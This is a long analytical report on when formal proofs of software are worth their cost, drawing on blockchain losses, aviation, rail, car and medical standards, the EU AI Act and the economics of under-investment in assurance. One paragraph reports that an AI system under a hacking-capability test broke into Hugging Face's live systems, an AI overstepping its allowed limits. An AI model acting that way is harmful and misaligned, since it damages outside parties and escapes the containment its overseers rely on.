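Bernardi and colleagues argue for more verification partly because software failures cost the United States an estimated $1.56 trillion in 2022. That figure is too broad to show whether a particular proof is worth buying, because it includes many failures that no affordable proof would have prevented. They acknowledge the harder problem that the benefits are difficult to quantify, since a failure that never happens leaves almost nothing to measure.

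### Blockchain code and the Balancer loss

Blockchain programs seem like ideal candidates for proof because they often hold large sums, anyone can attack them, and their owners can rarely recover what a thief takes. Formal verification of parts of Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on such programs, did not stop an attacker from taking about $128 million on 3 November 2025. This account comes from *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, published by Nethermind, which sells proofs for blockchain systems and says its view is "not disinterested".

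Balancer's loss shows that a buyer can't assume a partial proof removes most of the risk. It isn't evidence that a proof was wrong, because Nethermind doesn't say which properties of Balancer's code had been proved. By Nethermind's estimate, about 80 percent of the industry's losses in 2025 began outside the blockchain code, for example with stolen keys or deceived employees, so proofs about that code would not have prevented them.

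Nethermind still argues that the industry should buy more proofs. It estimates that faults in code cost $500 million to $700 million in 2025, and that spending on formal verification was almost certainly below $100 million. Both estimates come from a vendor, and comparing them doesn't show whether more proofs are worth buying, because under the decision rule that depends on how much loss the *next* proof would prevent. Another $100 million a year of proofs would have to prevent 14 to 20 percent of the losses from faulty code to pay for itself, and Nethermind offers no evidence on whether it would.

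Nethermind's more cautious claims are easier to believe because they go against its commercial interest. It says that formal verification isn't worth the cost for most software, and that fuzz testing finds many bugs for a fraction of the price. It recommends proofs mainly for small shared components, such as the programs that check whether a batch of transactions is valid, because an error in one affects everything that relies on it.

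Nethermind also describes how its engineers found two faults in a client's code while writing down exactly what the code should do, before they had proved anything. One was a rounding error, and the other could lock out a legitimate user. A buyer who can't afford a proof might therefore get part of the benefit by paying only for a careful specification, though this would give no guarantee about the code.

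### Where proof pays and where testing does

In these cases, the same few conditions determine whether a proof is likely to be worth buying. The table applies them to AI systems and the software and hardware around them.

| Condition | Favours proof | Favours testing |
|---|---|---|
| Size and stability | A short access-control program that rarely changes | A chatbot that its developer updates every month |
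| Specification | "The agent cannot read this folder" | "The agent should be helpful" |
| Reuse | A library inside thousands of products | A script that one office uses |
| Repair | A fault built into a chip | A fault on a website that engineers can fix in minutes |
| Attackers | Encryption software on the open internet | An internal tool for formatting reports |

A proof can be worth its cost even when each user has little to lose, if enough companies use the software. The proofs about open-source libraries described earlier might have cost up to $9,000 each in computing, and a week of a specialist's time at $150 an hour would bring that to $15,000. If a $15,000 proof removes 80 percent of the risk and lasts a year, it breaks even when the library's faults would otherwise cost its users a total of $18,750 a year. Split among 10,000 companies, that loss is less than $2 each, so no single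 company would pay $15,000 to avoid its share.

Gligor, Perrig and Basin (2023), in *Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security*, suggest proving only small, isolated parts of a large program and spreading the cost over its customers. They cite a fall in the price of verified code from $362 a line in 2013 to $40 in 2020, before AI models were writing proofs. At $40 a line, verifying three components of 72,500 lines each would cost $8.7 million, about what they estimate a company spends in a year recovering from three breaches.

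In one of their examples, the program has 1,994 vulnerabilities and the proofs remove only three, yet the seller covers its costs with 332 customers over two years. This works only if attackers would otherwise have used those three about as often as the rest. An attacker who finds them closed could use one of the other 1,991, and the customers would then have paid for almost nothing. The proofs are worth much more if an attacker who breaks into the rest of the program still can't get past the verified parts to anything valuable.

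The pump's maker could lower the price the same way. If its engineers moved the dose limit and motor controls into 500 lines of code that the rest of the software couldn't alter, even a hand-written proof at seL4's price per line would cost only about $181,000. The maker could then test the display, network connection and usage reports in the ordinary way, because a fault in any of them could no longer raise the dose above the limit.

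## How do aviation, rail, cars and medicine decide what needs proof?

Before buying a proof, the pump's maker needed to know how likely a serious fault was, but makers can rarely measure that. Engineers in regulated industries mostly avoid having to estimate it. They assess how much harm a component could do if it failed, assign it a matching criticality level, and gather the evidence that a standard lists for that level.

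Aviation grades software by how much harm its failure could do, from level A, where it could cause a crash, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets no failure rate for software because nobody can test it enough to show that it meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The standard requires developers to meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. These objectives include tracing every line of code to a requirement and testing it. At level A, someone other than the author must check 30 of the objectives.

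The table shows how the main standards treat formal proof.

| Field and standard | Levels, lowest to highest | Status of proof | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: DO-178C, with its supplement DO-333 | E to A | Accepted in place of some reviews and tests | Aircraft or equipment maker |
| Industrial control: IEC 61508 | 1 to 4 | Recommended at 2 and 3, highly recommended at 4 | Equipment maker or plant owner |
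| Rail: EN 50128 | 0 to 4 | Recommended at 1 and 2, highly recommended at 3 and 4 | Signalling supplier |
| Cars: ISO 26262 | A to D | Recommended at C and D | Carmaker and its suppliers |
| Medical devices: IEC 62304 | A to C | Not required | Device maker |
| Computer security: Common Criteria | 1 to 7 | Partly required at 6 and 7 | Software or chip vendor |

"Highly recommended" is weaker than a requirement, so a supplier can leave out the proof if it records its reasons, uses other suitable methods and satisfies the assessor. In all six fields, the company seeking approval pays for the evidence and recovers the cost through its prices if it can.

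### Replacing tests on aircraft

Developers of level A software must show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose a pump followed the aviation rules and its code said "if the door is open or there is air in the line, stop". One test with the door open would run that instruction, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test with the door closed and no air in the line, so that the pump keeps running. Level A needs a third, with the door closed and air in the line, to show that each condition can stop the pump by itself. A decision with ten conditions needs at least eleven tests, and someone has to write, run and review them all.

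Under DO-333, published in 2011, a developer can replace some of these tests with a proof that the code meets its requirement for every input. The developer must also show that the requirements are complete and that all the code has a known purpose. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about the source code cannot reveal a fault in the processor. Airbus had already used proofs instead of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, for some of the most critical software on the A380.

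An aircraft maker therefore has a commercial reason to buy proofs, as Intel did, because each one can replace a test it would otherwise have to pay for. The saving is greatest at level A, which requires the most tests. At level D the developer doesn't have to measure how much of the code the tests exercise, so a proof can replace much less.

### The driverless trains of Paris

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, grades a safety function by how much it has to reduce a risk. Suppose a tank would reach a dangerous pressure once in ten years, and a rupture is tolerable only once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it at level 3 of 4. This number applies to the whole safety function. For the software, the standard has tables of recommended methods, and formal proof is one of many.

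EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, adapts this approach to railway software. The best-known proofs in rail are older than both standards. Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with driverless trains, and its supplier, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B-method. Engineers using this method start with an abstract description of what the program must do and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version is consistent with the last. Software then translates the final version into ordinary code.

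Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, reported that the engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. This required 27,800 proofs. A computer found about 92 percent of them, and the rest took around seven person-months of work. The engineers did no unit tests, and Abrial reported that later testing and years of service revealed no bugs in the software.

Seven person-months is far less than the 11 person-years spent on seL4, which is a tenth of the size. But that figure excludes writing the program in B, which took much of the effort. Train control also suits formal proof, since engineers can state precisely that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track. The supplier did the work under a contract with RATP, the city's public transport operator, so passengers and taxpayers ultimately paid for it.

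### How carmakers grade a fault

Aviation levels depend on how bad the consequences of a failure would be. Carmakers using ISO 26262 also consider how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and whether the driver could avoid the harm. They score severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means the fault is hard to control. They then look up the level in the standard's table, which is equivalent to adding the scores. A total of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality control.

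A fault that could turn the steering wheel sharply at motorway speed might score 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes it level D. If the same fault could occur only while the car was towing a trailer, exposure might fall to 2 and the level to B. The people in the car would be just as badly hurt, but the carmaker could spend much less on evidence. In a driverless car, nobody on board can take over, so faults that a driver could have corrected tend to move up a level.

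Even at level D, a carmaker can follow ISO 26262 without proving anything formally. US law doesn't require carmakers to use the standard, although many write it into their contracts with suppliers.

### Medical devices and security certificates

Medical device makers put software in class A if it cannot injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. The sedation pump would be class C. The higher classes require more detailed design documents and tests, but the maker doesn't have to prove that the software never exceeds the dose limit.

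The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for more evidence about infusion pumps after receiving about 56,000 reports of problems between 2005 and 2009. It now recommends that makers submit a safety case for a new pump. In 2010 it also offered to analyse makers' code before they applied for approval, which moved a little of the cost of assurance onto the public.

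The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, is the only one of the six that requires formal work. At level 6 of 7, the vendor must supply a mathematical model of the product's security policy. At level 7, the vendor must also formally specify the product's functions and design, and prove that the two specifications agree, but need not prove that the code follows the design. The industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 a line, which is high compared with the cost of the seL4 proof, is for level 6.

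These levels measure how closely an evaluator has examined the product. They don't directly measure how much harm a failure could do, so a product that guards nuclear secrets could have a lower level than a bus pass. The vendor chooses a level, usually because a government or a large customer demands it, and pays a laboratory for the evaluation.

### Grossly disproportionate cost

British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer has to show that this is so.

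Suppose a fault in a chemical plant's control software has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an explosion that kills 20 workers. Over 25 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.05. British government departments value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so removing the whole risk would be worth £100,000. A proof that removed 80 percent of it would be worth £80,000.

A £200,000 proof would cost more than its £80,000 benefit, but under the British test the owner might still have to buy it. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, has set no fixed ratio of cost to benefit. It cites figures from the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, suggesting that a cost of up to about three times the benefit can be proportionate for risks to workers, and up to about ten times for high risks to the public. Three times £80,000 is £240,000, so the £200,000 proof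 would fall within the duty. A £1.2 million proof would cost 15 times its benefit, and the owner could refuse it.

Cheaper proofs can therefore expand what British law requires without any change to the law. An owner who reasonably rejected a hand-written proof in 2020 may not be able to justify rejecting an AI-written one now. But inspectors first ask whether a company follows recognised good practice, and turn to calculations mainly when good practice is unclear, so few owners are likely to buy proofs because of the law until proofs become normal in their industry. These calculations also depend on the same uncertain probability as the decision rule for the pump.

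### Learned components in aircraft

These standards assume that a person wrote down what the software should do and that a reviewer can trace each line of code to that intention. A neural network's behaviour depends on learned numbers, which a reviewer can't trace in this way. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can exercise all of a network's code. The coverage requirement that takes so much work at level A would then take almost no work to meet, and meeting it would show almost nothing about whether the network behaves as intended.

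The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by adding requirements for the data and training. Developers must show that the data suit the conditions the aircraft will fly in, that the network performs well on new data, and that small changes to its input don't cause large changes in its output. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, report that EASA would at first refuse any learned component at level A or B. It would also accept only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before flight.

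EASA also would not let a maker lower the assurance level of a learned component just because it was part of a larger system. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes give a part a lower level if an independent part guards against its errors. If that option isn't available for a network, a maker that adds an output checker pays for it without saving on evidence about the network.

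The European rules were still unfinished in late 2026. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the separate rules for each part of aviation. EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal when it described its work to Asian and Pacific regulators in September. Over the summer, it had also consulted on technical guidance that for the first time covers systems operating with no person present.

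The industry standard meant to support these rules is late too. SAE International and EUROCAE, the US and European standards bodies for aviation equipment, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's page, later listed it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B.

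The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead worked case by case. Its test case was a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude, replacing a program that needed much more computing. A pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the software is only level D. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a network and gives too little weight to how the finished network performs. They warn that makers may have to pay for certification twice if the two regulators don't converge on the same approach.

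### Does anyone ask for a proof about a network?

None of these aviation rules requires formal verification of a network. The closest is an EASA objective to provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse a network may do on new data than on the data used to develop it. Random testing of the kind described earlier can supply a simple bound, but it doesn't rule out any particular mistake.

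Proofs can serve as evidence for other objectives. In a joint project called ForMuLA, EASA and Collins applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, checking its stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended. The project shows that proofs can help with a real aviation product. It provides little evidence about networks that help fly the aircraft, because maintenance crews use these estimates on the ground.

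EASA's position on AI tools may do more to encourage proofs. EASA says that a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If EASA applied this to AI-written proofs, an engineer could use any AI model to write a proof about ordinary flight software, as long as a trusted proof checker accepted the proof. The software's maker would have to justify relying on the checker and the specification, but not the AI model, which would be far harder to justify.

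Carmakers have had separate guidance on AI since December 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional supplement to ISO 26262. Developers are to set safety requirements for the learned component, show that the data are adequate, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They may use formal methods in that argument but don't have to.

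The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, without requiring proofs about their networks. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asked makers to describe their training data, report performance for different groups of patients and plan how to monitor the device in use. Makers can also seek the agency's approval in advance for specified changes. The pump's maker could, for example, get permission to retrain the network every three months if each new version passed an agreed set of tests. It would not need a new application each time, but it would still have to pay for the tests.

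### Ninety-seven percent and nine nines

The National Academies reported at the end of 2024 that learned components fell far short of the old standards. The best image classifier they cited was right 97.0 percent of the time on a standard benchmark, while safety-critical systems commonly need an error rate of one in a billion. They concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone could not close this gap.

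The classifier's figure is mistakes per image, while the aviation target is catastrophic failures per flight hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if every mistake caused a crash, the classifier's error rate per image would need to be far below one in a billion. In practice, most mistakes do no harm, because the next image corrects them or another sensor disagrees.

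The Academies therefore recommend designing the whole system to tolerate a network's mistakes, for instance by adding radar or fault detectors. If their errors were independent, six components that are each wrong 3 percent of the time would all be wrong together less than once in a billion tries. But fog can make several sensors fail at once, so the maker can't assume independence, any more than it could with separately written programs.

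Another finding from the National Academies explains why proof has so small a role in the new rules. Each component of a conventional system has a written specification, but a learned component is, in effect, specified by its training examples. Even if verifiers could handle the largest networks, engineers would still lack a precise statement of what a pedestrian looks like. They add that proving robustness to small changes in an image may matter less for safety than proving it for changes in the weather, which are much harder to describe mathematically. They also call for new standards, regulations and testing methods, and for independent investigation of accidents and near misses.

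### Hiring and credit under the EU AI Act

Safety engineers grade a component by tracing how its failure could injure someone. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also covers harms that are not physical. It lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and it covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

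The Act does not divide its high-risk class into levels like A to E. A tool that ranks applicants for a small bakery must meet essentially the same requirements as one that ranks a million applicants a year. The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as some that do only narrow clerical tasks. The developer decides whether its system qualifies, and must record its reasons and register the system.

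*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the EU's high-risk rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, probably including the pump, now apply from 2 August 2028. Machinery moves to its own rules, due by the same date, and aviation stays with EASA. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the postponement as a general pause.

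A system already on the market before these dates does not have to meet the new requirements until its developer significantly changes the design. Further units of the same model can also be sold. This gives some developers a reason to release products early and then leave them unchanged, even when an update would make them safer.

The 2026 amendments also narrowed what counts as a safety component. Under their recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law), AI has a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only for convenience or better performance. An aviation engineer would instead ask what happens if the convenience feature fails. A developer's description of its product could affect how much evidence it has to provide, depending on how authorities apply the new wording.

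Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documents and logs, and allow for human oversight. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For hiring and credit, the developer assesses its own compliance, while many medical devices need an outside assessor. The Act doesn't require a formal proof, and "appropriate" is too vague to prove that a system meets it. Technical standards were supposed to make the term more precise, but they were late, which was one of the EU's main reasons for delaying these requirements.

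### What compliance with the Act might cost

In 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to as much as €14,500, or about 9 percent of the system's price. At the rate of $150 an hour used earlier, €6,000 to €7,000 would pay for only about a week of a specialist's time, enough to review one specification but not to write a difficult proof.

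A study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, gave a higher estimate of up to about €29,000 to meet the requirements for the same system, before allowing for work that companies already do. A company without a quality management system would need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to run it. A large medical-device maker already has such a system and can spread its cost over many products, but a start-up with a single €170,000 product could spend more on the system than the product is worth.

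The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that this applied the highest compliance cost far too widely, since most AI systems aren't high-risk and many companies already do part of the required work. All of these estimates predate the final text of the Act, and none measures what companies have spent.

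In the 2026 amendments, the European Union acknowledged that the burden had been heavier than expected, and blamed late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that its proposals could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The AI Act accounts for only part of that figure, which covers a package of digital laws. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. For example, if a faulty system wrongly rejects a job applicant in 2027, an estimate of companies' paperwork costs doesn't include the harm to the applicant.

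## Why might companies buy too little assurance?

Regulations set a minimum of assurance for some products, but beyond that, companies decide how much to buy. Economists have described four reasons why they might buy too little. Part of the loss from a failure may fall on other people, buyers may be unable to recognise a safer product, companies that share software may wait for each other to pay for its safety, and the market may reward speed before any faults appear. The theory behind all four is well developed, but there is much less evidence about the size of the shortfall.

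### A maker that bears a quarter of the loss

The $200 million loss in the pump example includes harm to patients and costs to hospitals. Suppose the maker had to pay only a quarter of it. The $0.9 million proof prevents $1.6 million of expected loss over ten years, but the maker's share of that benefit is only $0.4 million. The maker therefore doesn't buy the proof, and society misses a net gain of $0.7 million. The maker would need to bear at least 56 percent of the loss for the proof to be worth buying.

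The maker would refuse the proof even if AI wrote it for free, because ten years of upkeep would still cost $600,000.

In 2015, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the Gordon-Loeb model to include losses to outsiders. This raises the ceiling on spending from about 37 percent of the company's own expected loss to about 37 percent of the company's and outsiders' combined. The pump's total expected loss is $2 million over ten years, so the ceiling is about $736,000 for society but only about $184,000 for a maker that bears a quarter of the loss.

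These are upper limits, and the best amount to spend can be much lower. In the earlier example of the model, spending z dollars cut the risk to 1/(1 + z/500,000) of its original level. The table shows how much a company would spend if its risk fell according to that formula and it considered only its own losses.

| Share of the loss the company bears | Its expected loss | Its best spending | Risk that remains |
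|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 million | $500,000 | 50% |
| 75% | $1.5 million | $366,000 | 58% |
| 50% | $1 million | $207,000 | 71% |
| 25% | $0.5 million | $0 | 100% |

A company that bears a quarter of the loss spends nothing, because even its first dollar would save it no more than a dollar.

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, compared cash machine fraud in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that who bears the loss affects both how much a company spends on security and how well it spends it.

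In the summer of 2026, an AI system using OpenAI's models was being tested for its hacking ability when it broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in, and OpenAI took another five days to work out that its own test was the cause. Better containment at OpenAI might have spared Hugging Face this work. OpenAI attracted some alarming headlines, so the harm didn't fall entirely on outsiders.

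### Good pumps and bad pumps at one price

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers. Suppose the values of used cars to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so every car has the same price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. At any other price, the average car for sale is worth at most three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value each car more than its owner does.

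Anderson applied this argument to security products, and it could apply to the pump too. Suppose hospitals would pay $200 extra for a pump whose dose limit the maker had really proved. Sales of 5,000 pumps would then bring in an extra $1 million, enough to cover the cost of the proof. But if half the pumps sold as "verified" come with a proof of something trivial, and hospitals can't tell which, they will pay only $100 extra. The honest maker then gets only $500,000, which doesn't cover the proof, so it stops buying proofs. Once only trivial proofs are left, hospitals have no reason to pay extra for the label.

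Companies that buy AI models face a similar difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on how they handle safety, including their transparency and governance, and it gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades are for developers, so a buyer learns little from them about whether a particular product has a particular fault.

A buyer can run a proof through a proof checker, but also has to understand what the theorem means. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Mike Dodds says the results of a project to verify AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's encryption library, came with 30 or 40 written caveats. He says such caveats tend to disappear as engineers explain a result to executives and executives explain it to the publicity team, until the company announces that its system has no bugs. This can happen without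 anyone meaning to deceive.

An independent laboratory could interpret the theorem for buyers. Under the Common Criteria, however, the vendor pays the laboratory, and Anderson argued that this encourages vendors to look for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions. He was involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputed cases are likely to be worse than average, so they don't show how often the scheme fails.

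Akerlof pointed out that markets develop their own remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A maker that knows its product is good can offer a guarantee cheaply because it expects few claims. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security are as badly informed as buyers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely. If the objection is right, sellers cannot reliably predict the claims on their guarantees, and a proof is worth more than Akerlof's model suggests because it informs the maker as well as the buyer.

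### A hundred companies and one program

Many AI companies rely on the same open-source software to train and run their models. Suppose a hundred of them use one program, and each expects to lose $20,000 a year to faults in it. Spending $5,000 a year on assurance would halve the risk, and further spending would reduce it along the same kind of curve as before.

A company acting alone would spend $5,000. Once one company has spent that, no other would gain enough from spending more to justify it, so the total stays at $5,000 whether two companies use the program or a hundred. If all hundred acted together, they would spend $95,000 and cut the risk to a twentieth.

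The economist Hal Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that when a system's reliability depends on companies' combined effort, the company with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others do none. Total effort is always too low because that company ignores the benefit to the others.

Still, one large user can be enough to get a proof bought. In the earlier example, none of a library's 10,000 users would buy a $15,000 proof, because each would lose less than $2 a year. A cloud company that expected to lose $20,000 a year by itself would buy it, and the others could benefit for free. Amazon's encryption library is a similar case. Most of the code that Galois verified came from OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library, by way of Google's version of it. Other companies can benefit if they use the verified code.

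Companies don't always leave security work to each other. Suppose AI agents from five companies can all read the same customer database, and a leak through any agent exposes everything. Security then depends on the least careful company, and extra effort by the others is wasted. Varian shows that identical companies each have reason to do as much as is best for the group if they expect the others to do the same. But if one company finds security unusually expensive, it will do less, which limits the protection for all five.

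### "Ship it on Tuesday"

Anderson argues that it is often rational for a software company to release a faulty product early, with the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Software tends to become more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch once they have built their work around it. The first company to attract a large following can therefore dominate the market.

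If a proof delays a product's launch, the delay is part of the proof's cost. Suppose the pump's proof delays its launch by two months, and the maker would have earned $400,000 in each. The proof then costs $1.7 million in total, so even a maker that bore the whole loss would refuse it. But a rival that sells pumps to the same hospitals in the meantime may earn much of that $800,000. Profit that moves from one company to another isn't lost to society, so the proof may still be worth buying.

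AI developers are under the same pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's investor prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. On this reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. A prospectus has to warn investors about competition, so its wording may understate the company's ability to slow down.

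### What a seller of proofs hears from customers

Dodds has taken part in many sales calls for Galois, and most did not lead to a project. Customers often ask what they would get for a certain amount of time and money. Sometimes they would get only a set of definitions, because a proof brings little benefit until it is nearly finished. When Dodds suggests a project that takes four times as long and costs eight times as much, most customers don't call back. By contrast, a customer who pays for a few more tests will probably find a few more bugs almost immediately.

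Dodds says that many developers have "priced in" bugs and will pay almost nothing to have fewer. To Dodds's surprise, this is true even of some companies that make safety-critical vehicles and aircraft. One such company believed that its product was already more reliable than its competitors' and that reliability didn't affect its sales. It was more concerned about compliance testing, because it couldn't sell the product without millions of tests that its engineers had to write by hand.

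Dodds concludes that customers are mostly rational and that many proofs aren't worth the cost to them. This is good evidence against the idea that companies refuse proofs only because they don't understand them. But it doesn't show that society gets enough assurance, because customers consider their own costs and benefits rather than everyone's. If more reliability would not increase a company's sales, its buyers may already have as much as they want, or they may be unable to recognise greater reliability, and the company couldn't tell which from its sales.

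Dodds notes that research funding paid for seL4, CompCert and the encryption library HACL, which are among the best-known verified programs. These projects show that useful software can be verified, but not that companies would have paid for the proofs.

### Britain's £1 billion market

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 companies sold AI assurance in Britain and employed about 12,600 people. This market includes consulting, training and testing as well as any formal proofs. Only 84 of the companies were assurance specialists, while 225 were AI developers. Together, the 524 companies contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly revenue minus the cost of goods and services from other companies.

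For comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* estimated the gross value added of the country's AI sector at £11.8 billion, on revenue of £23.9 billion. Assurance was equivalent to about 9 percent of the sector, although different consultants produced the two estimates and may have counted differently. That isn't obviously too little, but nobody knows what the right share would be.

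DSIT estimated that possible demand exceeded the market's turnover by £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, so the estimate is weak evidence about the size of any shortfall. The researchers also surveyed 1,347 business leaders, interviewed 30 more and held focus groups with 35 members of the public. They found that demand was low partly because customers didn't understand the risks of AI, the regulations or what assurance could do. Most customers bought assurance to protect their reputations. Consumers' purchases also gave companies no clear signal about which risks mattered, much as we would expect from Akerlof's argument.

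The consultancy Frontier Economics names four barriers in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*: unequal information, benefits to outsiders, uncertainty about the AI market and failure to coordinate. Most resemble the mechanisms described above, but the consultancy identified them partly from economic theory, so its list is not independent evidence for that theory.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) concentrates on the supply of assurance. The main problems it lists are uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about AI systems and too little innovation. It says that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak, and promises £11 million to develop them. It also says the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to using AI fall, whereas the 2024 report projected £6.53 billion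 if growth continued at its recent rate. A threefold difference between forecasts made within a year of each other suggests that neither is reliable.

The government-backed consortium proposed in the roadmap began work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says that customers want assurance but that there isn't yet a profession that can provide it credibly. techUK represents technology companies, including some that sell assurance services.

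Defence is a useful test, because a military buyer would bear much of the harm if its AI failed. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) found that the risk of serious errors increases demand for assurance there. But confusion about what suppliers offer, restrictions on sharing information, lack of funding and slow purchasing limit that demand. Making buyers bear the losses from failure may therefore not be enough if they can't tell what assurance they are buying.

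### What AI developers spend

There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much any large AI developer spends on assurance. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates staffing and suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. But a headcount leaves out spending on computing and outside contractors, and many safety researchers do work unrelated to assuring products.

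*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) instead measures the share of companies' publications that concern safety. Its author warns that this share is a doubtful measure of the effort they put into safety. A company may publish its safety research to improve its reputation and keep its commercial research secret, in which case the share would overstate its safety effort. Neither measure can show whether developers spend too little.

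### Would cheaper proofs close the gap?

Some companies buy proofs when they expect to bear the loss themselves, as Intel did after its division fault and Amazon did for its cloud services. Low demand elsewhere may mean that testing is good enough. Dodds notes that many projects have few tests and no code review, and advises starting with cheaper measures. For a company in that position, buying a proof would probably be a mistake for society as well as for the company.

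Cheaper proofs could also solve part of the problem without any new policy. If the pump's proof cost $300,000 to write and $6,000 a year to maintain, the total over ten years would be $360,000. The maker that bears a quarter of the loss would then buy it, because its share of the benefit is $400,000. The table shows how likely the fault must be at each price for the proof to be worth buying.

| Total cost of the proof | Worth buying for society if the yearly chance is above | Worth buying for the maker if the yearly chance is above |
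|---|---|---|
| $1.8 million | 1 in 890 | 1 in 220 |
| $0.9 million | 1 in 1,780 | 1 in 440 |
| $0.36 million | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 1,100 |

At any price, the fault has to be four times as likely to make the proof worth buying for the maker than to make it worth buying for society. A lower price therefore moves the disagreement to rarer faults but doesn't end it. It also reduces the most society can lose when the maker refuses. The maker refuses only when the total benefit is less than four times the price, so society's net loss is at most three times the price. That is $2.7 million for the $0.9 million proof and about $1.1 million for the $360,000 one.

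Lower prices should help more with shared software, because only one user has to find the proof worth buying. They should also reduce delays if AI can finish a proof in days instead of months. Lower prices do little for buyers who can't judge what a proof means, and could leave them worse off, because a maker can now attach a valid proof of something trivial to any product for almost nothing.

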